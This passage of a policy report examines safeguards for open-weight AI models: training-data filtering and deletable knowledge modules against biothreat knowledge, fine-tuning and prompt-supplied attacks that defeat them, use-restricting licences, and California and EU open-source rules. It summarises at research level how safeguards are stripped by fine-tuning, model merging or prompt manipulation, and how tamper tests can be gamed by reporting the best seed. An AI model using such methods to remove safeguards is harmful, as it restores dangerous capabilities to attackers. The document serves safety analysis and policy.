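O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tried data filtering instead. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Their filter first searched each document for terms common in papers on dangerous biology. About 92 per cent of the documents in the main training set contained too few of these terms to be flagged. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all the flagged documents. In a milder version, used only for the last part of training, they kept the flagged documents that a small classifier labelled harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

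The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models still did poorly on the biology questions. The researchers report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after training. Harmless fine-tuning didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid one of those other defences. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, so filtering avoided the main drawback of TAR.

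The developers ran the attacks on their own models, which were small, had not been trained to follow instructions, and were weaker than other open models of their size. Multiple-choice questions about biology can't show whether someone could make a pathogen with a model's help.

Even needing 10,000 steps would not hinder an attacker much. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material may be harder to get. WMDP and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise. But only one group would have to assemble it, because others could download the retrained model.

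### When the answer is in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

The researchers could prevent this by adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics. A model with both defences resisted answering even when the passage was supplied. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage.

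This weakness may matter less than it seems, because someone who can find the right paper can usually read it without a model's help. However, a terrorist with little training might not know which papers to look for or how to combine them. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search the web better than novices, and that models with expert knowledge may likewise search better than models without it. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be less useful to a terrorist than an unfiltered one. As far as they know, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

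Honest biologists can use the same weakness. A vaccine laboratory could give its own papers to a filtered model and recover some of the help that filtering removed.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to plant false beliefs. They had another AI model rewrite dangerous biology papers to include errors, and added the altered papers to the training text. This was no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology papers helped the models exploit clues in the multiple-choice questions.

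### Modules that a developer can delete

A filtered model has the same gaps in its knowledge for every user, so a company that wanted to offer virology to approved laboratories but withhold it from the public would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to get both versions from one training run. The researchers, mainly from AE Studio, an AI company, collaborated with Anthropic.

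GRAM is a training method that gives the model a module for each sensitive subject, which is a small group of added parameters spread throughout the model. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both its general parameters and its virology module to predict the next word. This training always updates the module but only sometimes updates the general parameters. Virology knowledge therefore builds up mostly in the module, which the developer can later delete. With four modules, a single training run yields 16 possible combinations of kept and deleted modules.

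The researchers tested this on a model with 800 million parameters. They trained it on 16 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and computer code, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, with little loss of general ability. Unlearning looked effective at first, but fine-tuning mostly reversed it.

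The researchers measured what a model had lost by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on all the data. A score of 1 means the model predicts text in a subject as well as the ordinary model does at the end of training, and 0.6 means it does as well as the ordinary model did 60 per cent of the way through. For a removed subject, a lower score is better.

GRAM's most useful result for real training may be that it tolerates missing labels. Someone has to identify the virology papers among billions of documents, and will miss some. When the researchers removed the labels from half their data, the filtered model still scored 0.85 on the subjects filtering was meant to remove, because the unlabelled papers went into general training. GRAM scored 0.60. Once labelled papers have made a module specialise in virology, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled ones as well.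 However, the researchers removed the labels at random, whereas a real filter might miss every paper in a particular language.

Their tampering test was much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The attacker fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many, and the researchers expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge.

Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Removing a subject reduced performance on it more in larger models, compared with ordinary models of the same size. But the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, which is what matters to an attacker who has only the modified model. Even the largest model was far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the researchers don't know how later training to follow instructions would affect the separation.

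Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned the research in his July reply on open weights as work that might make them safer. An open-weight developer could delete the dangerous modules before publication and keep the complete model on its own servers for approved users. A developer that wanted only the public version would have less reason to choose GRAM over filtering, although GRAM handles missing labels better.

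### Why biology suits these methods better than hacking

These methods work best when a harm depends on specific facts that come from a small and recognisable part of the training text, as some dangerous biology does. A model can explain photosynthesis, write a contract or repair a spreadsheet without information about which mutations help a virus spread between mammals, so removing papers on those mutations need not make it worse at such tasks.

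Hacking skills are harder to separate from useful ones. Someone who wants to attack a hospital needs a model that can read unfamiliar code, find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. The hospital's own programmers need nearly all the same skills to find and fix the flaw. A developer could filter collections of attack code out of the training data, but a model that is good at ordinary programming might work out much of what was missing. Gpt-oss failed OpenAI's hacking tests mostly because of general weaknesses, such as stopping too soon, that a developer would want to fix in a product.

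The cybersecurity results in these experiments are therefore less encouraging than they look. TAR lowered scores on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while ordinary code in other programming languages stayed in the general training text. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting the papers, but the researchers didn't test whether the model also became worse at breaking into computers.

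Casper and colleagues list how to separate offensive from defensive cyber skills as an open question for data filtering. Biology has a milder version of this problem because vaccine research and weapons work overlap. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed more than 8 per cent of all documents, many of them harmless.

Filtering training data also does little against harms that need no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text from a model's training data did not consistently make it harder to fine-tune the model to be toxic. They suspect that abusive language and willingness to help a criminal are general tendencies, which a model can learn without precise facts.

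For biology, filtering would help most in the first open-weight models to reach a dangerous level of skill, provided every developer at that level used it.

### Whether a law could require them

A law could require developers to filter dangerous biology out of their training text, and a large company could comply. Casper and colleagues read documentation from ten language-model developers. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, though some of those passages described later safety training instead. None mentioned tamper-resistant training.

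But obeying such a law would not guarantee a safer model. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but according to Casper and colleagues, its researchers found the filter ineffective. Companies rarely publish enough detail, such as how much text they removed, to explain why one filter works and another doesn't.

An inspector would also struggle to confirm what went into a training run. Cryptographers are developing ways for a developer to prove that it trained a model as stated, for instance without certain documents, while keeping the training data secret. These proofs currently take far too much computing power for runs with trillions of pieces of data. The inspector could examine the developer's data and filtering code confidentially, but would have to trust that the developer had used them in the training run.

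Lawmakers might instead set a target for tamper resistance, such as surviving 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. But the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack unless the rule also fixes how much text each step uses, how much each step changes the weights and what the text contains. Researchers measure attacks in steps, tokens, computing power or human effort, and a defence that survives one choice of settings can fail under another. People can also weaken safeguards without fine-tuning, such as by merging the model with another. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not have to change its weights, because manipulating its prompts or internal calculations takes far fewer resources.

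Chance affects the results too. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared two defences, RepNoise and BECON, by how harmful models were after an attack. It repeated the experiment with three random seeds, numbers that set the chance elements of a run. RepNoise scored about 16, 44 and 37, where lower is safer, while BECON stayed between 24 and 28. If the law set a pass mark of 30, BECON would pass in all three runs and RepNoise in one. A company that reported only the best run for each defence could call RepNoise the safer one.

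*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides open-source software for comparing models with and without their safeguards, and found no public sign that leading open-weight companies were rigorously testing the difference. OpenAI published such tests for gpt-oss the following month. Casper and colleagues say that no toolkit yet covers the full range of tampering, and that nobody knows which attacks an assessor can safely leave out. They also know of no tamper-resistant safeguard against users supplying dangerous information in the prompt.

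A legal requirement for a particular built-in safeguard would therefore be premature. If lawmakers instead set a fixed limit for altered models, filtering would count only as far as it lowered a model's score. An assessor could make that test harder to game in several ways:

- choose attacks that the developer hasn't seen in advance, including some that don't involve fine-tuning;
- give the altered model a search tool and relevant papers, since filtered models can use both;
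- repeat each attack with several random seeds and judge the model by the worst result;
- record what each successful attack cost, including the cost of collecting the training text.

Such a test would also give developers a reason to improve their filters. Casper and colleagues observe that private companies have little incentive to build robust safeguards for open-weight models.

The European Code already comes close to such a test by requiring safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks. A developer might one day meet this requirement for biology by filtering training data, if the results from small models hold for large ones. No comparable method for hacking exists or seems close.

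A company has to filter the text before it trains the model, but it learns whether the filter worked only when it tests the finished model. If the filter failed, the company may have to repeat the training, which is the most expensive part of development. Regulators would therefore have to announce the limit, and the subjects it covers, well before a training run begins.

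## Use-restricting licences in place of monitoring

A developer that can't train hacking skills out of its model can still forbid people to use the model for hacking. A use-restricting licence lets anyone copy and modify the weights but forbids certain uses. Such a licence needs no accounts, filters or logs, so it looks like an easy substitute for monitoring. California requires developers of image, video and audio generators to include certain terms in their licences.

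### How the terms work

Suppose the man who wants to attack a hospital downloads a model under a use-restricting licence. The licence lets him copy the weights, run them on his rented server and fine-tune them, but forbids him to write malicious code with them. If he gives an altered version to a friend, he must pass on the same restrictions. If he attacks the hospital anyway, the developer can revoke his permission and tell him to delete his copy, but the model will work just as well on his server without that permission.

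Many developers release weights under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, which were written for ordinary software and allow any use. The best-known alternatives are the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) and the terms that Meta and Google wrote for their Llama and Gemma models. OpenRAIL-M, a RAIL licence from 2022, covered early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

| Licence | Forbidden uses | Duties of someone who shares the model | How permission can end |
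|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | Keep the copyright and licence notice | It has no termination clause |
| Apache 2.0 | None | Include the licence, keep notices and mark changed files | The copyright permission is irrevocable, but the patent permission ends for anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent |
| OpenRAIL-M | A list that includes breaking the law, exploiting children and giving medical advice | Put the same restrictions in any agreement with the next user | The developer reserves a right to restrict use that breaks the licence, "remotely or otherwise" |
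| Llama 4 licence | Those in Meta's acceptable use policy, including malware, weapons and military uses | Supply the licence and display the words "Built with Llama" | Meta can end it after a breach, and the user must then delete the model |
| Gemma terms, up to Gemma 3 | Those in Google's prohibited use policy | Supply the terms and bind the next user to the restrictions | Google can end it after a breach, and the user must then delete the model |

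OpenRAIL-M also contains a closed-deployment assumption. It covers models that people download, yet it reserves a right to restrict use of the model remotely and includes a term that users should make reasonable efforts to run the latest version.

Some of the restrictions have little to do with safety. As TechTarget's *A legal minefield* notes, Meta's licence limits commercial use above a certain number of users. The threshold is 700 million monthly users, so the clause affects only Meta's largest competitors. TechTarget also lists a ban on using Llama to train competing models, but Meta relaxed that ban in 2024 with Llama 3.1.

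Other restrictions prohibit useful work. A company that built a medical advice tool on a model under OpenRAIL-M would break the licence, no matter how good the advice was. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that such restrictions "may be well intended in some cases but are difficult to interpret".

Several large developers have since moved to simpler terms. DeepSeek's early releases had use restrictions, but its more recent models use the MIT licence. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, and Nvidia has replaced its own licence with OpenMDW, a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation. Developers may have a legal reason to make the same change, since a model with use restrictions can lose the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. Some models still carry restrictions, such as those in Amazon's acceptable use policy for Ergo. Stephen O'Grady of the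 research firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and classed 40 as not closed, half of them as "open weights" and half as "weights available", a label that TechTarget says may signal use restrictions.

### Whether a court would enforce them

The legal force of a licence depends partly on whether copyright protects the weights. If it does, anyone who copies them needs the owner's permission, even someone who got the file from a friend and never saw the terms. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on a contract, which ordinarily binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who clicks "accept" on Meta's download page has probably done so, but someone who takes the same file from a file-sharing network probably hasn't.

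Copyright protects human expression, but a training program sets the weights automatically. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that a weights file is "basically data" with no copyrightable works in it. A developer could reply that its staff made creative choices when they selected the training text and designed the model. It would then have to persuade a court that the billions of numbers in the file contain human expression because of those choices.

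*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford, argues that copyright largely does not cover model weights or outputs, so it is unclear whether a developer has anything to license. Contract law may not fill the gap, because federal copyright law can override state-law claims that would create something like a private copyright. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building rival models to do even worse in court than bans on harmful uses.

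Henderson and Lemley also thought that courts would have good reasons to reject many of these terms, which can discourage honest research and restrict competition. They conceded that developers would then have fewer ways to prevent misuse, but wanted legislatures to decide which uses of AI to forbid.

Doubts about whether copyright covers model weights matter less for permissive licences than for use-restricting ones. If a developer has no rights over the weights, users of an MIT-licensed model can still do as they like, but a use restriction binds only those who agreed to it by contract. OpenMDW, a permissive licence, handles the uncertainty by granting whatever copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights the publisher has. That approach doesn't help a developer that wants to restrict use, because it must hold at least one of those rights to bind users who haven't agreed to a contract.

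### Why a licence can't replace monitoring

Even a fully enforceable licence would not help a developer detect violations. To act against the hospital attacker, the developer would have to learn of the attack, identify him, show that he used its model and sue him in a court with jurisdiction over him. A host's logs can help with most of these steps, whereas a licence is useful only after someone else has found the attacker and the evidence.

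A use-restricting licence adds little when the misuse is already a serious crime. Breaking into a hospital's network can lead to prison, and someone willing to take that risk will not be deterred by the possibility of losing permission to use a language model.

Use restrictions influence people who want to stay within the law. A bank's lawyers will read the licence before the bank uses the model, and a cloud company will not want to advertise a service that breaks it. A developer could also use its licence to place duties on companies that can monitor use. Very large operators of Kimi K3.1 Pro already need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and such an agreement could require them to keep logs and report serious misuse. This would substitute for the developer's own monitoring, but it wouldn't cover an individual running the model on a rented server.

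*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (2024), by Daniel McDuff and his co-authors, found roughly 40,000 software and model repositories with responsible-AI licences by the end of 2023. They also interviewed people who had chosen such licences, compared the clauses, and concluded that the licences needed standard wording to avoid confusing users. The count reflects publishers' choices and does not measure how users behave. Many of the repositories may also have inherited the restrictions from an earlier model, since these licences require people to pass them on.

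There is little evidence that use restrictions are enforced. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024 that people regularly broke these terms, but that no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction. The only enforcement they found was platforms suspending some accounts, which requires users to have accounts in the first place.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a chatbot for military use on an early Llama model. Meta's terms forbade military uses, and the company said this use was unauthorised. But Meta had no account to close and no way to disable the researchers' copy. The breach came to light because the researchers had published a paper about their work, which a criminal would not do.

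Since Llama 3.2, Meta's acceptable use policy has also forbidden people to remove a model's safety measures. That clause did not stop anyone from writing the free software that the Financial Times used to strip the safeguards from Llama 3.3. The clause may strengthen Meta's case when it asks a hub to delete an altered version.

### California's compulsory licence terms

California's AI Transparency Act is an unusual attempt to back licence terms with a statute. It doesn't apply to the hospital attacker's code. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, the Act defines generative AI systems to include text generators, but its duties apply only to images, video and audio.

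The legislature passed the Act in 2024 as SB 942. A provider whose system had more than a million monthly visitors or users would have to put a "latent disclosure" in whatever the system made, a machine-readable mark giving the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. The provider would also have to offer a free tool for detecting its own marks.

SB 942 extended the marking duty to licensees through licence terms. A provider that licensed its system had to require the licensee by contract to preserve the system's ability to add the mark (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1000 (Becker)*, 2026). If the provider learned that a licensee had removed that ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee had to stop using the system. The Attorney General, a county counsel or a city attorney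 can seek an injunction against a licensee who keeps using it (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*).

This arrangement suits a company that licenses an image generator to a few business customers under signed contracts, but it is much harder to apply to a model that thousands of unknown people have downloaded.

In October 2025 Governor Newsom signed AB 853, which postponed the providers' duties to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms, makers of recording devices and sites that offer models for download. SB 1000, which he signed on 30 September 2026, revised the Act again and took effect immediately. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026), SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold. A student who publishes a fine-tuned image generator that Californians can use may now have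 the same basic duties as OpenAI, although she can rely on a qualifying third party's verification tool instead of building her own.

SB 1000 also set out to change the licence rules. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft of 9 June cut the deadline for revocation to 72 hours. The draft made several other changes:

- The duty to terminate would apply when a modified system no longer complied with the Act in any respect, not only when someone had removed its ability to add marks.
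- It would apply only if the provider knew that an "identifiable" licensee had made the change.
- A licensee who lost permission would have to stop sharing the system as well as using it, including copies and modified versions.
- The provider would have no duty to monitor or investigate what licensees did.

The clause was still in the bill in mid-August, when supporters were urging the legislature to keep it. National Law Review's summary of the signed law doesn't mention licence terms, so the June wording is good evidence of what lawmakers were trying to do but may not match the law now in force.

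### The June draft applied to a downloaded model

An advertising studio in Fresno downloads an open-weight image generator, disables the marks it puts on images and sells realistic pictures of politicians. A rival tells the developer, which confirms the report. Under the June draft, the developer then has three days to revoke the studio's licence. Once it does, the studio must stop using the model and take down any copies it has shared.

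An open-weight developer can fully comply with a rule that requires a use-restricting licence instead of monitoring. It can write the required terms before release, wait for someone to report a breach and send the licensee a letter. A host could also close the licensee's account and know that the licensee had lost access.

The letter could still have more force than an ordinary licence termination. Once the developer sent it, the Act itself would forbid the studio to continue, and public lawyers could ask a court to stop the studio without first proving that copyright protects the weights. However, the bill moved the licence rules to a different subdivision without updating the enforcement section's reference to them. If lawmakers didn't correct this drafting flaw, the studio's lawyers could argue that the power to seek an injunction no longer applied.

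The draft applies to fewer people than its wording about copies suggests. If an anonymous user posts an unmarked version on Hugging Face, the developer may be unable to identify whose licence to terminate, and has no duty to find out. If other people have already taken copies from the studio, the letter to the studio doesn't end their permission.

### What sites that host weights must do

AB 853 instead deals with anonymous uploads by regulating the sites that host them. According to the law firm O'Melveny, from 1 January 2027 websites and applications that offer source code or model weights for download may not knowingly make available a generative AI system that doesn't place the required disclosures in its output. Hugging Face and GitHub, which both offer such downloads, wouldn't have to trace whoever uploaded such a system, but they would have to stop offering it once they knew the disclosures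 were missing.

A hub may struggle to decide which files comply. The mark includes the date and time, which differ for every picture, so the weights alone can't supply them and the software that runs the model has to. A developer can publish its weights with software that adds them, but a user can run the same weights with software that doesn't.

On a strict reading, no downloadable image generator reliably places disclosures, and hubs would have to delete nearly all of them. On a lenient reading, the developer only has to supply software that adds the disclosures by default. The lenient reading is more sensible, and the signed version of SB 1000 supports it by requiring the latent disclosure only "to the extent technically feasible". The lenient reading would still let hubs delete versions whose publishers had deliberately removed that software.

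Removing the million-user threshold means that hubs have to consider more systems. Before SB 1000, a hub could argue that a hobbyist who published a model had no duty to place disclosures, but that argument is now much weaker. A cautious hub might respond by asking every publisher of an image model to certify compliance, or by blocking downloads in California.

Hubs have less to fear from the penalties than providers do. Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under The California AI Transparency Act And Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) reports a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for providers, large online platforms and makers of recording devices, but the firm's list omits hosting platforms. A provider that left out its marks for 30 days could owe $150,000. A hub that knowingly offered one unmarked model for as long might owe $5,000, though officials could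 count each model as a separate violation.

### The dispute over revocation

The Assembly committee recorded no opposition to SB 1000 on 16 June 2026. Shortly afterwards GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, joined Mozilla, Hugging Face and the image-generator company Black Forest Labs in a letter asking for changes. GitHub said that open-source licences are meant to be perpetual and irrevocable so that people can safely build on one another's work, and that a duty to revoke them would create uncertainty throughout the software supply chain. The coalition also thought the duty unnecessary, since the Act already covers developers who modify and deploy AI systems. It preferred the EU's code of practice on transparency, which it said accepts documentation telling downstream users about best practices.

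The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, accused the companies of misleading legislators. Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, gave the organisation's case:

1. None of the widely used generative systems is free software, so the conflict is imaginary.
2. Permissive licences such as MIT let a distributor add further terms, including the ones California wants.
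3. The GPL already ends the permission of anyone who breaks its terms. It is the best-known copyleft licence, meaning one that requires people who share modified versions to do so under the same terms.
4. If the GPL and the Act did conflict, the GPL tells distributors what to do, and a developer could also add a suitable term to it.

Kühn's first point is correct if "free software" covers the whole system. In RedMonk's survey, none of the 40 non-closed models qualified as open-source AI. Software Freedom Conservancy's *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000*, a template letter for supporters, likewise claims only that the companies release no "end-to-end" generative system under an open-source licence. But the dispute is about the licence on the weights. Black Forest Labs published the weights of an image generator, FLUX.1 schnell, under Apache 2.0, whose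 copyright permission is expressly irrevocable. The missing training data doesn't make that permission easier to withdraw.

A developer could lawfully publish future weights, but not under plain MIT or Apache 2.0. It would have to add a term letting it withdraw permission from people who changed how the model marks its output. Most open-source developers would say that the licence was then no longer open source, because people could not modify the model as they liked. The developer also could not add the term to copies that people had already received under the unaltered licence.

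Kühn is right that open-source licences can end, and GitHub overstates its case if it means that they never do. But the GPL ends when someone breaks the conditions that keep the software free, such as the duty to share source code, whereas California would have a developer end a licence because of what a modified system fails to do.

The fourth point helps the coalition more than the Conservancy. Under the GPL, a distributor who can't satisfy both the licence and another legal obligation must stop distributing the work. Kühn thinks the chain of events needed for this is very unlikely, but if it happened, an open model would no longer be available, which is the outcome the coalition fears. Adding a term may not solve the problem either. Version 3 of the GPL allows only certain kinds of additional restriction and lets recipients remove the rest, so the developer would have to show that a duty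 to preserve marks was one of the permitted kinds.

WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people record and verify evidence of events such as human rights abuses, supported the Conservancy. It said that marks usually disappear downstream, when a licensee strips them out or another company reprocesses the file. If some AI content carries marks and some doesn't, viewers will learn that the marks are unreliable. WITNESS called licence termination the "only tool available" to stop a licensee from operating an unmarked system.

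WITNESS is right about where the problem lies but wrong that only one tool can address it. With no user threshold, a licensee who makes a modified generator publicly accessible in California is probably also a provider, with a separate duty to add marks and separate penalties. The coalition's claim that revocation is unnecessary is strongest for such licensees. It is weaker for the Fresno studio, which uses its modified model privately and publishes only the pictures. The studio may not count as a provider, so the Act might not apply to it without the licence rule.

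The coalition's proposal would not stop the studio either. A note in the documentation would help a careful company keep the marks working, but the studio disabled them on purpose.

California could have exempted open models. Mondaq's *California’s 2026 Legislative Session Wraps* (2026) reports that, in the same session, the legislature exempted open-source operating systems from its age-check law. A similar exemption for open models would have freed every image generator under an open licence from marking its output. Legislators had a good reason not to offer it, since the Assembly committee's analysis described how people had used open-source models to make fake nude images more cheaply and easily.

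Although the coalition has the better argument about licences, WITNESS has the better one about the gap that would remain without revocation. A law could close that gap without involving the developer by making it an offence to knowingly disable a generator's marks and publish realistic images from it without labelling them as artificial. Officials could then act against the Fresno studio as soon as they had evidence, whatever the model's licence and whether or not copyright protects its weights. Developers could keep using MIT or Apache 2.0, but they would have to supply working marking software and explain how to keep it on. Researchers who disable marks to test them would break no rule if they labelled what they published.

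## How open-source exemptions are written

In 2026 California's legislators exempted open-source operating systems from one law but declined to exempt open image generators from another. Lawmakers who exempt open releases have to decide who qualifies, which duties to waive and what ends the exemption. Depending on those choices, the same model can be exempt under one law and fully covered by another.

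The European Union's AI Act has two main open-source exemptions. One covers AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots or spam filters, and the other covers general-purpose models, which people build into products.

### Open systems

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, with three exceptions. The Act still applies to a system that someone markets or uses for a high-risk purpose, such as law enforcement. It also applies to prohibited practices, such as social scoring, and to systems that interact with people or generate content.

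These exceptions leave very little to exempt. Osborne (2025) points out in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that the remaining systems pose minimal or no risk, and that their developers have no obligations under the Act anyway. The exemption therefore doesn't help developers of open-source spam filters, who have nothing to be exempted from, or developers of open-source chatbots, who don't qualify for it.

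Article 25(4) is more useful to people who write software tools. Suppliers to a company that builds a high-risk system must normally give it written documentation, but the article exempts suppliers of open-source components. The exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models.

### Less paperwork for open models

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the EU AI Act exempt the developers of some open general-purpose models from three duties, provided the model is below the systemic-risk level. The developers don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities about how they trained and tested the model, or separate documentation for companies that build on it. Developers based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there.

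Developers covered by the open-source exemption must still publish a summary of the content they used for training and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting owners who have reserved their rights. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, also requires every developer to cooperate with the authorities as necessary.

The European Commission explained this division in its July 2025 guidelines. Publishing a model's weights and information about its design already makes it fairly transparent, so documentation is less necessary. But publication reveals little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties covering both remain.

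The reasoning behind the exemption is weaker for testing. To qualify, a developer must publish information about the model's capabilities and limitations, but not the full test results. People who download the model can run their own tests, but they can't work out from the weights how the developer trained the model or what the developer found before release.

None of the three waived duties depends on continuing control of the model. A company that has published its weights can write documentation as easily as one that hosts its model. The exemption therefore does not address the criticism that safety rules assume closed deployment. It also does little harm to safety, since none of this paperwork would have helped anyone catch the man who attacked the hospital.

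The French consultancy inno³ calls the Act's exclusion of open AI "largely formal", partly because the copyright and summary duties remain. That is a little harsh. Suppose five people in Montreal train a model with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold, and publish it under an open licence. They still have to summarise their training data, but they don't have to maintain two sets of documents or pay for a representative in Europe.

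### What the licence has to allow

Before the guidelines came out, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) warned that the Act's term "free and open-source" was ambiguous. A strict reading that required developers to release their data would exclude most open-weight models, while a loose reading might let capable and risky models escape scrutiny.

The paper overstated the consequences of the strict reading by saying that models which failed to qualify would face the full duties for systemic-risk models. A less capable model that fails to qualify loses only the exemption from paperwork.

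The Commission's definition is loose about data and fairly strict about licences. A developer must publish the weights, information about the architecture and enough instructions for others to use the model and build it into products. It doesn't have to publish the training data or code, so a model can qualify without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition.

The licence must give people four rights:

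- Access: anyone interested can obtain the model without paying. The developer may check users' identities for safety or security, but may not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.
- Use: people can use the model for any purpose, with a narrow allowance for safety restrictions.
- Modification: people can alter the model without payment or other restrictions.
- Distribution: people can pass on the model and their own versions. The developer may ask for credit and require them to use the same or comparable terms.

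If any of these rights is missing, the developer loses the exemption. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include restricting use to research or non-commercial purposes, banning redistribution and requiring a separate licence above a certain number of users. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* that a licence can still qualify if it lets people sell modified versions under closed terms.

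Safety restrictions on use are acceptable if they address a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. They must be proportionate to the risk and use objective criteria that don't unfairly single out particular users. A ban on using a model to make weapons would probably be acceptable. A general ban on anything the developer considers harmful might not be, because users couldn't tell what it covered.

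The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

### Three licences against these conditions

| Licence | Terms that matter most | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
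| Apache 2.0, which Google uses for Gemma 4 | Allows any use, and requires people to keep notices and mark changes | Passes |
| OpenRAIL-M, which covered early versions of Stable Diffusion | Forbids medical advice, and reserves a right to restrict use remotely | Probably fails |
| Llama 4 licence | Requires a separate licence for companies above 700 million monthly users | Fails |

Apache 2.0 is the easy case. Its conditions concern credit and notices, which the Commission accepts.

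OpenRAIL-M comes closer to qualifying for the exemption. Its ban on exploiting children and its requirement to pass that ban on to the next user both fit the allowance for safety restrictions. The ban on medical advice is harder to defend as proportionate, because it covers good advice as well as bad. The licence also lets the developer remotely restrict use by people who break its terms. This is a problem because the Commission wants a licence to guarantee that the developer won't use its intellectual property to restrict use, and the developer could use this right to enforce all of the licence's bans.

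The user threshold in the Llama 4 licence closely matches one of the Commission's examples of disqualifying terms. It makes no difference that the clause affects only a few giant companies. Moonshot's requirement that very large operators of Kimi K3.1 Pro make a separate agreement would probably fail for the same reason.

Meta might not qualify for the exemption even if it removed the user threshold, because its acceptable use policy also forbids people to remove a model's safety measures. The Commission allows safety terms that restrict *use*, but it defines modification as free of restrictions. On a literal reading, a developer could lose the exemption for forbidding people to remove a model's refusals. California has tried to make developers include a term that forbids disabling the marks on AI-generated images, and such a term could have the same effect.

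The Commission could fix this by extending its allowance to cover narrow safety terms on modification. The change would have little practical effect, because such terms are hard to enforce and the exemption is small. Even so, a developer shouldn't have to choose between including safety terms and qualifying for the exemption.

### Charging money and collecting data

A developer can also lose the exemption by charging for the model. The European Commission's *Recital 103* page counts paid technical support among the ways of making money from an AI component. Read literally, it could exclude nearly every company that earns anything from its open models.

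The Commission's guidelines are more generous. Under them, the exemption depends on whether people have to pay to use the model. A developer loses it by charging businesses, even if universities can use the model for free. A developer also loses it by making people buy support before they can get access, or by offering the model only on its own website with paid advertisements. Developers can still sell optional support and premium versions with extra features, as long as the model itself remains free and open.

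A company that publishes its weights and also sells hosted access, as Moonshot does, can keep the open-source exemption because nobody has to buy the hosted version.

The Commission treats a demand for personal data much like a demand for money. A developer loses the exemption if it requires names and email addresses before download and then uses them for marketing. It can collect the same details if it uses them only to keep the model secure and gains nothing commercially. So an open-weight developer could check who downloads a risky model without giving up its open-source status.

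### Other ways to write an exemption

| Rule | Who or what qualifies | What it waives | What remains | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 2(12) | Open-source AI systems | The whole Act | Nothing under the Act | High-risk use, a prohibited practice or a duty to disclose AI |
| AI Act, Articles 53(2) and 54(6) | Open-source general-purpose models | Two sets of documentation and an EU representative | Copyright policy, training summary and cooperation | Payment, a disqualifying licence term or systemic risk |
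| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Organisations that support open-source software without selling it | Most of a manufacturer's duties, and fines | A security policy, cooperation and some reporting | Selling the software as a manufacturer |
| California's AB 1856 | Distributors whose terms allow copying, redistribution and modification | The duties of an operating system provider | Any duties as an app developer or app store | Changing the terms |
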